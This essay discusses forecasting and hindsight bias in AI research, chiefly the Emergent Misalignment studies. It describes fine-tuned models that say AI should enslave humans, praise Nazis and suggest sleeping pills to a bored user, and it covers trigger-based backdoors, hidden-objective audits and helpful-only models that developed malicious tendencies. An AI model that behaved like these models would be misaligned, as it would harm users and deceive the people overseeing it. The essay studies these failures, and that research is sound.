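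In *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), Casper himself judged which of his predictions came true. Everything he had given more than a 50% chance happened, and nothing he had given less than 50% did. His average Brier score was 0.022, far better than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time.

The predictions were fairly easy, though, since Casper had noted beforehand that researchers had already done the first three things on the list in earlier papers, while most of the others required a method that could compete with existing ones. No rival forecast exists for comparison, and a colleague who followed the field might have scored about as well. Casper also had to use some judgment in counting Anthropic's work on safety-related features as a demonstration (number 3) but not as a fix (number 6), which he did because Anthropic hadn't shown that it was competitive.

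A bigger limitation is that the predictions are mostly about what Anthropic would do. Prediction 1 comes true if people inspect the features, even if the features turn out to be meaningless. Casper gave no probability for Anthropic's main question, which was whether a method that had worked on a tiny model would work on a large one.

### How a good forecast gave a score of −0.74

Casper also scored the paper. For each prediction with probability p, it gained 1 − p if Anthropic did the thing and lost p if Anthropic didn't. The three successes earned 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26, and the seven failures cost exactly 1.00, which gives −0.74. There is a shorter way to get there. Every prediction costs p whatever happens, and every success adds 1, so the score is the number of successes minus the sum of the credences:

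3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper expected 3.74 of the ten things and got three, so the paper scored −0.74. This score measures the paper against his expectations, not his skill as a forecaster. If he had given 0% to all ten, the same paper would have scored +3, even though his forecasts would have been terrible. Unlike the Brier score, this rule would reward a forecaster for giving everything a low probability.

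Casper took the score as a sign that the paper had "underperformed" his expectations, and it did fall short, but only by 0.74. If the ten outcomes were independent, his credences imply a standard deviation of about 1 for the total, so a shortfall of that size is ordinary. They also imply a one in three chance that none of the last seven outcomes would happen. Once Anthropic had done the first three things, the paper could not have scored lower.

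He also said he was beginning to worry that Anthropic's interpretability work was better explained by "safety washing", meaning research that mostly serves to make a company look responsible. The shortfall is too small to support a claim about Anthropic's motives. His better arguments are that Anthropic picked its own examples and didn't test its edits against other ways of changing a model, and neither depends on the score.

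### The replies to Casper

Casper had complained that Anthropic's publicity led others to claim that interpretability was solved. A commenter who agreed with most of the post thought this was unfair, because Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that much remained to be done, and the false claim came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in letters to politicians. Casper called such points "basically fair", though he still thought broad statements about interpretable features had contributed to the misconception.

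Another reader defended the choice of experiments, arguing that it was important to learn whether the method worked on larger models and that people could have argued for either answer in advance. The reader added that outside researchers could run many of the missing tests, but not the one on larger models. This seems to me the strongest reply, because it concerns the question the ten predictions left out.

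A third asked whether turning features up and down already counted as a practical task. Casper answered that a fair test would start with someone else's list of edits and compare the autoencoder with the other methods used for such edits. He conceded that the comparison would be awkward, because an autoencoder needs a lot of computing power before it can make its first edit.

### The next paper, or the next year

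In October 2024 Casper made a new set of eight predictions in *Five tiers of rigor for safety-oriented interpretability work*. They were about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He gave a 60% chance that the researchers would find and fix a harmful behaviour that the training data covered, in a way that could compete with the usual methods. He gave each of the other seven predictions between 10% and 20%.

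Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to the resolution criterion. He said that if his colleagues got a good result on any one of the eight, they would probably write a paper about just that. They might also publish a negative result, or a paper on some other use. The contents of "the next paper" depend on how a team divides up its work, so he recommended asking whether each thing would happen by a fixed date.

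Casper replied that his credences added up to 165%, so he expected one paper to do 1.65 of the eight things, which didn't seem crazy to him. But Shah was right, because under Casper's scoring rule a paper that achieved one of the eight superbly and nothing else would score 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, and so count as a disappointment. Casper partly admitted this when he promised not to complain too much if that happened.

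Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, had set up one of two prediction markets with deadlines. It was on whether sparse autoencoders or a similar method would beat the standard alternatives on a practical task within about a year. The market's probability was 63% when Casper wrote, which he thought was surprisingly low.

The Manifold market would resolve "yes" if at least eight of Casper's original ten things had happened publicly by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Anyone could supply the evidence, not just Anthropic. It resolved "no" on 2 June 2025, after its creator presumed that answer and left a short period for objections. Three of the ten had already been done, so a "yes" required at least five of the other seven. The market would therefore have resolved "no" whether researchers had managed none of those seven or four of them.

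### Finding things and fixing them

Public predictions with credences don't seem to have become common in interpretability since then. Some researchers have used blind tests, which guard against hindsight in another way. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. A blind team has to commit to an answer before it learns the truth, so it can't decide afterwards that the objective was obvious.

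This is probably closer to what Casper wanted than anything in the 2024 paper, but it doesn't clearly meet his October predictions. The two closest predictions (at 60% and 15%) required researchers to fix a harmful behaviour as well as find it.

That difference may matter more generally. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are good at finding concepts nobody was looking for, and less effective for acting on concepts people already know. The distinction would explain why an audit went well while so many of the edits and fixes Casper hoped for didn't happen. But its proponents drew it after seeing which results were positive, as Ines did with her curve. They could test it by listing tasks nobody has tried and writing down, for each one, whether they expect the autoencoder to beat the alternatives.

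## Predictions about alignment experiments

Alignment researchers disagree about how often their experiments produce surprising results. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky called most of the field's work "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". That year, a forum commenter guessed that more than 80% of the work behind papers from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, dealt with results their authors could have predicted once they had the idea.

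Rohin Shah replied that this didn't match his experience. Looking back over his AI papers, he found only two where he could have predicted how the first method he tried would turn out. He had written one of those to explain an idea rather than to discover anything, and he wasn't sure about the other.

Shah also described a talk he had given about a robot that infers what people want from the state of its surroundings. Some of the results confused him. Many people in the room thought for a while and then explained why he should have expected them, and he is fairly sure that some said they weren't surprising. Shah wasn't convinced, and he later found that one of the mathematical results he relied on gave wildly variable answers in his setting. When he fixed this, the robot did what he had originally expected, so the people at the talk had been explaining results caused by a fault in the method.

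Shah thinks experiments look predictable because people usually read about them in finished papers. Readers can guess that the method worked, since the researchers probably wouldn't have published otherwise, and the introduction tells them what kind of success to expect. If a method was supposed to raise scores in a video game but only made learning faster, the introduction will be about fast learning. The commenter withdrew the 80% estimate. Neither cited a log, so both were relying on memory. But hindsight bias would make Shah remember his results as more predictable than they were, and he remembered them as hard to predict.

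### A model trained on insecure code

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which tested these intuitions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. The users in the training data hadn't asked for the holes and weren't told about them. After this training, the model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, suggested sleeping pills to a bored user, and chose leading Nazis as guests for an imaginary dinner party. It misbehaved only some of the time, and otherwise answered much as before.

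The researchers found this by accident. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a post from that week on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes Jan Betley's account. In an earlier project, the team had trained models on insecure code to test whether the models could describe their own behavior. Someone also asked the models whether they were aligned with human values. Their self-ratings were low, so the team checked whether the ratings were accurate.

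Training on secure code did not cause misalignment, and training on insecure code caused little when the user in the training data asked for the code for a computer security class. Training on lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, produced some misalignment without any code. The team could also train the model to misbehave only when a trigger appeared.

### Hiding the real results in a list

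Before releasing the paper, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know the results. Respondents read a long list of possible experimental outcomes, which mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the work, announced that respondents had found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

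Suppose Tom asks Ines how surprised she would be if a model trained on insecure code praised Hitler. She can guess that it happened, because he probably wouldn't have thought to ask otherwise. Readers of Alex Turner's maze questions could make the same kind of guess. If Tom instead includes the question in a list of thirty, and most of the other results are invented, Ines can't tell which results are real and has no reason to adjust her answer.

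The invented outcomes also show how she uses the scale. If she rates the real results at 8 out of 10 and the invented ones at 4, the real results surprised her more than usual. If she rates everything at 8, she may just find AI surprising in general.

This is a good design, but hiding the results doesn't make the comparison neutral, because the team chose the alternatives, and dull ones would make the real results look stranger. Detail matters too, since "the model praises Hitler" is bound to seem less likely than "the model says something offensive". Surprise ratings, unlike probabilities, also don't have to add up to a fixed total, so Ines could call all thirty outcomes very surprising, including the one where nothing unusual happens.

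Evans doesn't seem to have published the number of survey respondents or their ratings, so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone was surprised or a few people were very surprised, or how they rated the invented outcomes. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he called the survey "little" and said he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

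### People who said they had expected it

When the paper came out, some people on Twitter said the result was obvious. One of them, Will, argued that the team had trained the model to work against people in one area, so it was fairly natural that it would do so in others. Evans answered that researchers who hadn't seen the results did not expect them. Will replied, "Fair play", and said he disagreed with those researchers.

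The survey shows only what the people asked had expected, as with the lost wallets. Mowshowitz thinks it proves that most people who called the result obvious were misreporting what they had believed, but it doesn't, because Will wasn't in the survey. To measure hindsight bias, the team would have needed to give the same list to a second group who had read the paper, as Fischhoff did with his endings.

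Evans's better answer to Will was that the paper contains many findings and a good theory should explain most of them. Will's argument explains why insecure code might make a model hostile, but it is less clear why a list of numbers would.

Some people said they were surprised. Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome", and thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that if training on bad code makes a model bad in general, then many kinds of good behaviour must be tied together inside it. Another user said that by default he would have expected the model to become less capable and to volunteer to hack things. Colin Fraser wrote that he had predicted the result and was still surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably.

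Two of the scientists who reviewed a later version of the paper for *Nature* also disagreed about whether the result was surprising. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee calls the step from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". The other argues that it isn't, because a 2024 paper had shown that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, so training on a narrow dataset could switch off refusal everywhere.

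That explanation doesn't fit the evidence well. Betley and colleagues found that their model behaved differently from one trained to accept harmful requests. A loss of refusals would explain why a model helps a user who asks for something harmful, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would suggest something harmful to a user who says he is bored.

In the first round of review, the same referee had called the finding novel and "an unexpected generalisation effect". The referee called it unsurprising after the revision. In between, they may have thought harder about the 2024 paper, which they had already raised in the first report as something to investigate. But nobody had asked either referee for a forecast before they read the manuscript, so the editors could not tell whose sense of surprise to trust.

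### What a broad expectation is worth

In a later forum discussion, one commenter said that emergent misalignment was exactly the kind of thing they would have predicted five years earlier. They had always thought that training would generalise in "a ton of crazy ways" and that developers wouldn't get what they wanted. A model might care about tampering with its own reward, about some weird moral principle, or about predicting text in some abstract sense.

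The strongest reply is that expecting strange behaviour is different from expecting a model to act like a cartoon villain. None of the commenter's examples resembles that. Another participant made this point, noting that people had expected misaligned AI to be alien and inscrutable, while these models play a character any reader would recognise.

We can put rough numbers on the difference. Suppose three researchers make forecasts before the experiment:

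| Forecast | Probability given to "acts like a villain" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 95% that nothing changes outside coding, with the rest spread over fifty kinds of misbehaviour | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |
| 90% that something goes wrong, spread evenly over the same fifty kinds | 1.8% | 5.8 bits |
| 20% that the model becomes a villain, because chatbots play characters they have learned from text | 20% | 2.3 bits |

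The second researcher deserves credit for giving the result 18 times the probability that the first did. People who always expected strange generalisation were closer to the truth than people who expected narrow training to have narrow effects. But the third researcher gave the result 11 times the probability that the second did, and the second researcher did not predict that asking for the insecure code would make the problem go away.

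A user called roon came close to the third forecast, but only after reading about the result. He said it was unsurprising because chatbots' personalities come from the characters available in their training text, though he was surprised by how far the effect spread. Evans didn't know of anyone who had written down a 20% chance beforehand.

The commenter could fairly answer that the details don't matter, because a result that most researchers failed to foresee still supports the view that they have very little ability to predict how a model will generalise. This view is reasonable but hard to test, because almost any odd result would support it. The commenter could make it easier to test by naming something that would count against it, such as a year in which researchers correctly forecast most of the results on a list like Evans's.

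In another forum discussion, about whether AI models had turned out better behaved than people feared in 2022, one participant argued that the evidence didn't change their view. They then noticed how hard it was not to feel that they had held the remaining view all along, when the evidence had in fact counted against other views that had since lost support.

### Forecasts about the follow-up experiments

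After the paper came out, people could still predict the results of the next experiments, and a few came close to doing so. Fraser suggested that the effect was a reversal of OpenAI's own training. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to write secure code and to avoid dangerous advice, so training it to write insecure code might also make it more willing to give dangerous advice. He proposed trying the experiment on a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. If he was right, the effect should be weak or absent in that model.

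Betley and colleagues later ran that test. When the prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", a base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58% of the time, compared with 2.6% for one trained on secure code. When both speakers were labelled as users, the figures were 5.6% and 1.6%. This is strong evidence against Fraser's theory, although the second *Nature* referee objected that the paper's test of base models was too similar to the training data. Fraser had called his idea "just spitballing" and gave no probability, so his prediction can't be scored. But unlike the people who found the result obvious, he had named an experiment that could prove him wrong.

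Janus, another Twitter user, predicted that stronger models of the same kind would show stronger effects. In an April 2025 talk, also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported a larger effect in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. This result supports the prediction only weakly. In the original paper, the effect was already clearest in GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, so it was fairly safe to guess that the trend would continue.

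### How large is the effect?

The survey was about kinds of behaviour, and Evans mentions no rates in describing it. A researcher might be astonished to hear that a model usually praises Hitler, but only mildly surprised to hear that it does so once in a hundred answers. Several critics think the effect is rarer than the publicity suggested.

Johnson, a forum user, pointed out how much the figures depend on the test questions. Betley and colleagues used eight questions for their main results and also preregistered a set of 48:

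| Model | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on insecure code | The main eight | 20% |
| GPT-4o trained on insecure code | The 48 preregistered | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o trained to accept harmful requests | The 48 preregistered | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5, a smaller open model, trained on insecure code | Either set | 4–5% |

Johnson objected that the team hadn't explained how it chose the eight questions. If it picked ones that had already produced striking answers, the 20% overstates what a typical question would show, for the same reason that Tom's best analysis of six would overstate his results. The preregistered questions don't have this problem, and on those the insecure model was hardly worse than one that had only learned to comply. The second *Nature* referee also wanted more test questions because the rates dropped so far on the preregistered ones.

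Despite the drop, it is still odd for a model to give one hostile answer in twenty after training only on code, and Evans argues that even 5% would be unacceptable in a deployed system. But the registered test supports a more modest claim than the one that spread on Twitter.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) seemed to answer the critics. It used three new datasets, including one of bad medical advice, to train small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. For earlier small models, the figures were 6% and 69%. Johnson replied that the new training data looked much more like the test, since bad medical advice is closer to bad marriage advice than insecure code is. One of the paper's authors answered that a model trained to recommend the wrong vitamin had gone on to suggest murdering a husband, which they considered a large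 step. They did not resolve the disagreement, because neither had a way to measure the size of the step.

Other critics questioned what the tests measure. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual method of grading answers overestimates the effect. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

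Johnson also listed predictions of his own, which is unusual for a critic. One was that models trained this way would still refuse harmful requests, however many bad answers they learned to give. In July 2026, Rao, Gong and colleagues reported something close to this in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a model on risky financial advice, and a standard test of harmful requests showed no strong sign of misalignment. However, Johnson deserves only a little credit, because the original paper had already distinguished its model from one that accepts harmful requests.

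### Predictable, but not predicted

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but doubt that it is as robust as earlier papers claimed. They trained a misaligned model on good financial advice, and it seemed to recover after only 40 examples. It then stayed well behaved even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could make the model misaligned again. They used one model and mainly one kind of advice, and the length difference explains the surprising recovery more than the misalignment. It would have been easy to come up with an explanation for the quick recovery, as Shah's colleagues did for his robot.

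A month later, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argued that the effect is ordinary generalisation, which researchers can predict before training. Their method has four steps:

1. They run the original model on the training examples, record its activations and take the average.
2. They do the same for each of 822 test prompts and measure how far the prompt's activations are from that average.
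3. They fine-tune the model on the harmful data.
4. Another AI model rates how evil the fine-tuned model's answer to each prompt is, from 0 to 100.

Prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and evil answers was −0.73. Li and colleagues also rewrote datasets without changing their content, for example turning medical advice into code. Switching from advice to code cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average, which supports Johnson's point that the training data's similarity to the test matters.

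The correlation of −0.73 may overstate how closely distance and rating are related for single prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and averaged the ratings in each group, and they appear to have calculated the correlation from these averages. Averaging removes most of the noise. In a simple model with 20 prompts per group, a correlation of only about −0.23 across single prompts could produce one of −0.73 across the averages. The researchers also reported the layer of each network with the best correlation, which they could choose only after seeing the results, though they found the pattern in many layers.

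More importantly, the distance predicts which prompts will draw the worst answers, but not whether those answers will be evil or, say, badly spelled. Li and colleagues already knew the answers would be evil, and chose prompts that a model could plausibly answer that way. Their result makes emergent misalignment less mysterious, but it gives no reason to think that the survey's respondents should have predicted it in early 2025. Li and colleagues could now commit to one layer and one measure of distance, choose a dataset nobody has tried, and publish a ranking of the prompts before training.

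*Training model to predict its own generalization* lists emergent misalignment among the "less surprising forms of generalization". That may well be right today, after so many follow-up papers, but the effect could still have been surprising when it was first found.

### Making developers predict their own tests

Betley and colleagues ended a presentation of their work by saying, "We should not be surprised by our models in this way". In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan proposes a way to find out how often models would surprise their developers. He points out that developers test a model on a limited set of tasks, while its users will try far more. If the developers can't predict how it will do on new tests, they probably can't predict what it will do in public either.

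He imagines a regulator that must approve risky models before release. It would run what he calls a prediction evaluation:

1. The developer submits the model and the results of its own tests.
2. The regulator designs new tests of the same category of task, with more varied inputs.
3. The developer reads a detailed description of the new tests, in a monitored setting where it can't run them.
4. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed.
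5. The regulator runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions.

If the developer did little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the predictions improve.

Chan gives 50% as the score for guessing on yes/no questions, but that is right only if the model succeeds about half the time. If it fails nine tasks in ten, a developer who always answers "no" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan also suggests a better standard, a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power was used to train it.

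He points out that some errors are worse than others. A developer who underestimates what a model can do may release something dangerous. But if the regulator punishes underestimates more, developers will exaggerate. We can see by how much if they give probabilities and the regulator uses a Brier score that counts underestimates double. A developer who believes q does best by writing

p = 2q / (1 + q)

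so someone who thinks success is 50% likely should write 67%. The regulator could work backwards from the 67% to the 50%, but it would be simpler to score the forecasts evenly and be cautious when deciding what to do about them. Chan's own suggestions are to judge the reasoning behind each forecast as well, or to penalise developers who overestimate consistently.

He is unsure whether the scheme is worth the trouble. A developer could run the extra tests without predicting anything, and if they all show that the model is safe, it may not matter that some of the details were surprising. Perhaps nobody predicts the results of such tests well, in which case the scores wouldn't help tell careful developers from careless ones. Companies could check this with little effort by having their own staff predict the results of tests they already plan to run.

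Emergent misalignment shows another limit of predictions, which is that a forecaster can be wrong only about questions that somebody thinks to ask. The regulator in Chan's example writes new tests of the same category as the old ones, so a model trained on code would face more coding tests. Its developer might predict every result correctly and never learn how the model answers questions about dinner parties. Betley's team asked its questions because of an odd answer in a different project.

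Even people who know about the effect may not look for it. Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that its staff could measure the models' capabilities. The company meant the models only to be obedient, but they turned out to have some malicious tendencies too, and the people using them to help develop the next generation of models hadn't realised.

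## When AI systems forecast or run the experiments

Most research groups can't recruit a panel of experts before every experiment, but they can ask a language model what to expect. Researchers test these forecasts by giving a model the description of a study without its results and asking it to pick between possible outcomes or estimate a number. They then compare its answers with the actual results and, if they can afford it, with the answers of human experts.

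### Picking the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test called BrainBench, in which 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal were paired with altered versions that report different results. Neuroscientists and language models had to pick the original. The researchers measured each version's perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the text's tokens higher probabilities, and counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice. The models averaged 81.4% correct, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists.

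The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have used the background and methods too, not just noticed sentences that looked wrong on their own. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. A high score therefore shows that a model has learned which results tend to go with which methods, but not that it reasons as a neuroscientist does. Spotting a true result next to a false one is also easier than predicting it from the method alone.

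### Which of two ideas will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a language model a harder task. The model reads about two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and predicts which will do better on most of a set of benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers and gave it a tool for searching older papers. The resulting system picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

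Without fine-tuning, the model got about 52%, which the researchers describe as no better than guessing. That is a little harsh, because they asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and marked the pair wrong if the answer changed. Guessing at random each time would have scored 25% on average.

Published papers usually report that the new method won, as Rohin Shah pointed out about alignment research. A model could therefore predict results well by always picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues removed the dates and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea also had little effect on the system's predictions.

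The comparison with people is weaker. Groups of five language-technology researchers judged 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right on 22, about what guessing would give. The system was right on 29, but a lead of seven could easily be due to chance. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, raises the human score to 27.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat leading general models at comparing research ideas to forecast which will succeed. It doesn't measure how much the fine-tuned models help researchers choose what to work on.

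### Predicting the size of a change

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effects of changes to programs for eight old machine-learning competitions. Models also proposed the changes, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Each forecasting model read the code, its current score and the proposed change, then predicted the new score. Across 269 changes, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. R² ranged from 0.94 for spotting toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. No human experts made forecasts for comparison.

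Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. However, they selected the large changes by their results, and any imperfect forecaster will seem to underestimate changes selected that way. Someone using the forecasts needs to know how large the actual change is, on average, when the model predicts a given change. Their figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1 standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 (0.49 divided by 0.61, the slope of their fitted line). For the other four models it was 0.6 to 0.7. By this measure the forecasts were too extreme, as are people's forecasts of social science experiments.

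A group's records of its own experiments may matter more than its choice of model for predicting new results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models. When Claude Opus 5 predicted the results of experiments it hadn't seen, its ranking of them had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true ranking. This rose to 0.77 when it could read earlier experiments from the same setting. In a comparison of 13 models in one setting, the weakest with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). When a model used its forecasts to pick three experiments out of sixteen, having the records reduced the missed gain by 58%.

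Forecasting is harder in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly and experts about 20%, but the experts were better at judging which of their answers to trust. They were right about 80% of the time when they thought an outcome was highly predictable without running the experiment, and about 5% when they thought it wasn't. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they rated the outcome. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

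### Answers the model may have read

These scores would be weak evidence of forecasting ability if the models had seen the results in training. A model that has read the paper is like Fischhoff's students who had read how the Gurkha war ended. Telling those students to ignore the ending did little to reduce its influence on their judgments.

The usual precaution is to test a model only on results published after its training data ends. Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each pair to be newer than the training data, and limited the search tool to older papers. But outsiders must rely on the developer for the cut-off date, and results often circulate in talks and drafts before publication.

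When Vivalt had models forecast economics experiments from their preregistrations, she tried to exclude results the models might already have seen. She left out studies whose findings had already appeared in public, even if only described in words, and inspected papers whose results the models had forecast almost exactly. She also asked the models to flag any result they remembered. They flagged none from the 39 papers she kept but did flag some from papers she had excluded, so asking can catch at least some leaks.

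On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, measured in standard deviations of each outcome. Always predicting no effect would have given an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given 0.035. If a paper's results had leaked to the model, its error on that paper would be tiny. Since a few papers with large errors account for most of the average, Vivalt argues that removing a leaked paper would barely change it. Another weakness is that only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions that models drew up from the registered plans survived matching with the papers and the other checks. If researchers left disappointing outcomes out of their papers, nobody could score forecasts of those outcomes.

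Unpublished results are a safer test because the model is less likely to have seen them in training. Wen and colleagues tried their system on 33 pairs from a project that had never appeared online, and it got 21 right. Coin flips would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), the forecasts were also accurate for unpublished studies.

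Running new experiments, as Bansal and colleagues did, prevents an AI system from recalling the exact results, but it could still recall similar ones because people have been posting solutions to those competitions for years. Recalling similar results is closer to experience than to hindsight, but it may not help with a new problem.

### A model's forecast in the log

If Tom can't find anyone to forecast his next run, he can give a model his plan and ask for the probability of each outcome. He should save the answer with the exact prompt, the model's version and the date. A model can also make the forecast after the run, provided its training data ended before the run and the prompt doesn't hint at the result. This is an easier version of Fischhoff's idea of sending a disguised version of the Oregon warden's case to other wardens. Asking beforehand is still better, because someone who knows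 the result can keep rewording the prompt until the forecast makes the result look surprising.

If a model makes the predictions, the record shows what the model expected, which may differ from what people in the field expected. On BrainBench, the difficulty of items had an average correlation of 0.75 between models, but only 0.15 between models and experts. Asking five models is therefore a poor substitute for asking five experts, and a model's failure to predict a result is weak evidence that the result was new to experts.

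If Tom copied the model's forecast into his log as his own, what he himself expected would again exist only in his memory. If the forecast failed, he couldn't trace the error to any belief of his, and his calibration chart would measure the chatbot's accuracy instead of his. The model's forecast might well be better than his. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as 119 experts at forecasting a large behavioural study, and that people who could consult a GPT-4 chatbot forecast more accurately. Tom can keep both forecasts by writing his own first and putting the model's on a separate line. A large gap between the two is worth investigating before he spends money on the run.

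### Searching for surprises

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system that uses surprise to decide which experiments to run. Given a dataset, a language model proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code to test it. The system measures surprise in four steps:

1. It asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the yeses, k₁.
2. It shows the model the test results, asks n more times and counts the yeses again, k₂.
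3. It turns the counts into two Beta distributions, which spread probability over every possible degree of support, θ, from 0 to 1. The one for before the test is Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁), and the one for after it is Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂).
4. It calculates how far the second distribution has moved from the first:

Bayesian surprise = ∫ after(θ) × log[after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ

Unlike surprisal, this measures how much a result changed the model's beliefs. The system counts a result as surprising only if the average belief also crosses 50%. With ten questions before the test and ten after it, the rule would work like this:

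| Yeses before | Yeses after | Average belief before | Average belief after | Bayesian surprise | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 75% | 41% | 4.6 bits | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | 58% | 45% | 0.7 bits | Yes |
| 9 | 2 | 83% | 55% | 3.7 bits | No |

In the last row, the model's answers went from nearly all yes to nearly all no, but the system doesn't count this change, even though it counts the much smaller one above it. The second distribution includes the old answers as well as the new ones, so a strong initial belief is hard to overturn.

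The system treats hypotheses as branches of a tree and spends more of its tests on branches that have produced surprises, while still trying new ones. With 500 tests on each of 21 datasets, it found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search methods.

Agarwal and colleagues also had three people with advanced degrees in science or engineering judge each finding. The judges found 67% of the findings surprising, compared with 11% when the system instead searched for findings that the model itself labeled surprising. However, they rated the findings from both searches about equally interesting and useful. In a separate check of 175 experiments on one dataset, about 98% were valid tests of the hypothesis, and about 98% had code that followed the plan.

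None of these checks shows that a surprising finding would hold in new data. Searching for surprising findings even favours chance patterns, because a well-informed model would not predict them. The system could set aside part of each dataset and retest its surprising findings on that part.

### When an experiment costs a dollar

People can search this way too when experiments are cheap. Many researchers now use language models as participants in experiments, for example by having them negotiate or play economic games. Suppose Ines tests whether a polite prompt makes a model more generous, and it doesn't. If she tries 50 independent versions of the experiment, she has a 92% chance of at least one "significant" result. At a dollar and 30 seconds each, the 50 versions cost $50 and take 25 minutes, and readers of her paper will see only the version that worked.

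*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much an experiment's result can depend on choices such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could therefore pick three models that agree and misleadingly report that the finding generalises.

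Her template asks researchers to register:

- the exact version of each model, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random its answers are
- the full text of every prompt
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
- what to do with refusals and garbled answers
- every model and prompt they will use to check that the result is robust, all of which they must report
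- how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether those trials shaped the hypothesis

The economist John Horton and his colleagues argue that preregistration suits expensive experiments, and that when one costs a dollar, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because anyone can now afford to try hundreds of versions. Others say that researchers should publish their code instead, so that anyone can rerun the experiment. But the code reproduces only the published version, and busy reviewers are unlikely to try the alternatives.

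Another objection is that any single registered version is arbitrary. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests registering a range of versions, along with a rule for combining their results. Others fear that registration will discourage chance discoveries, and she gives the usual answer that researchers can report them as exploratory.

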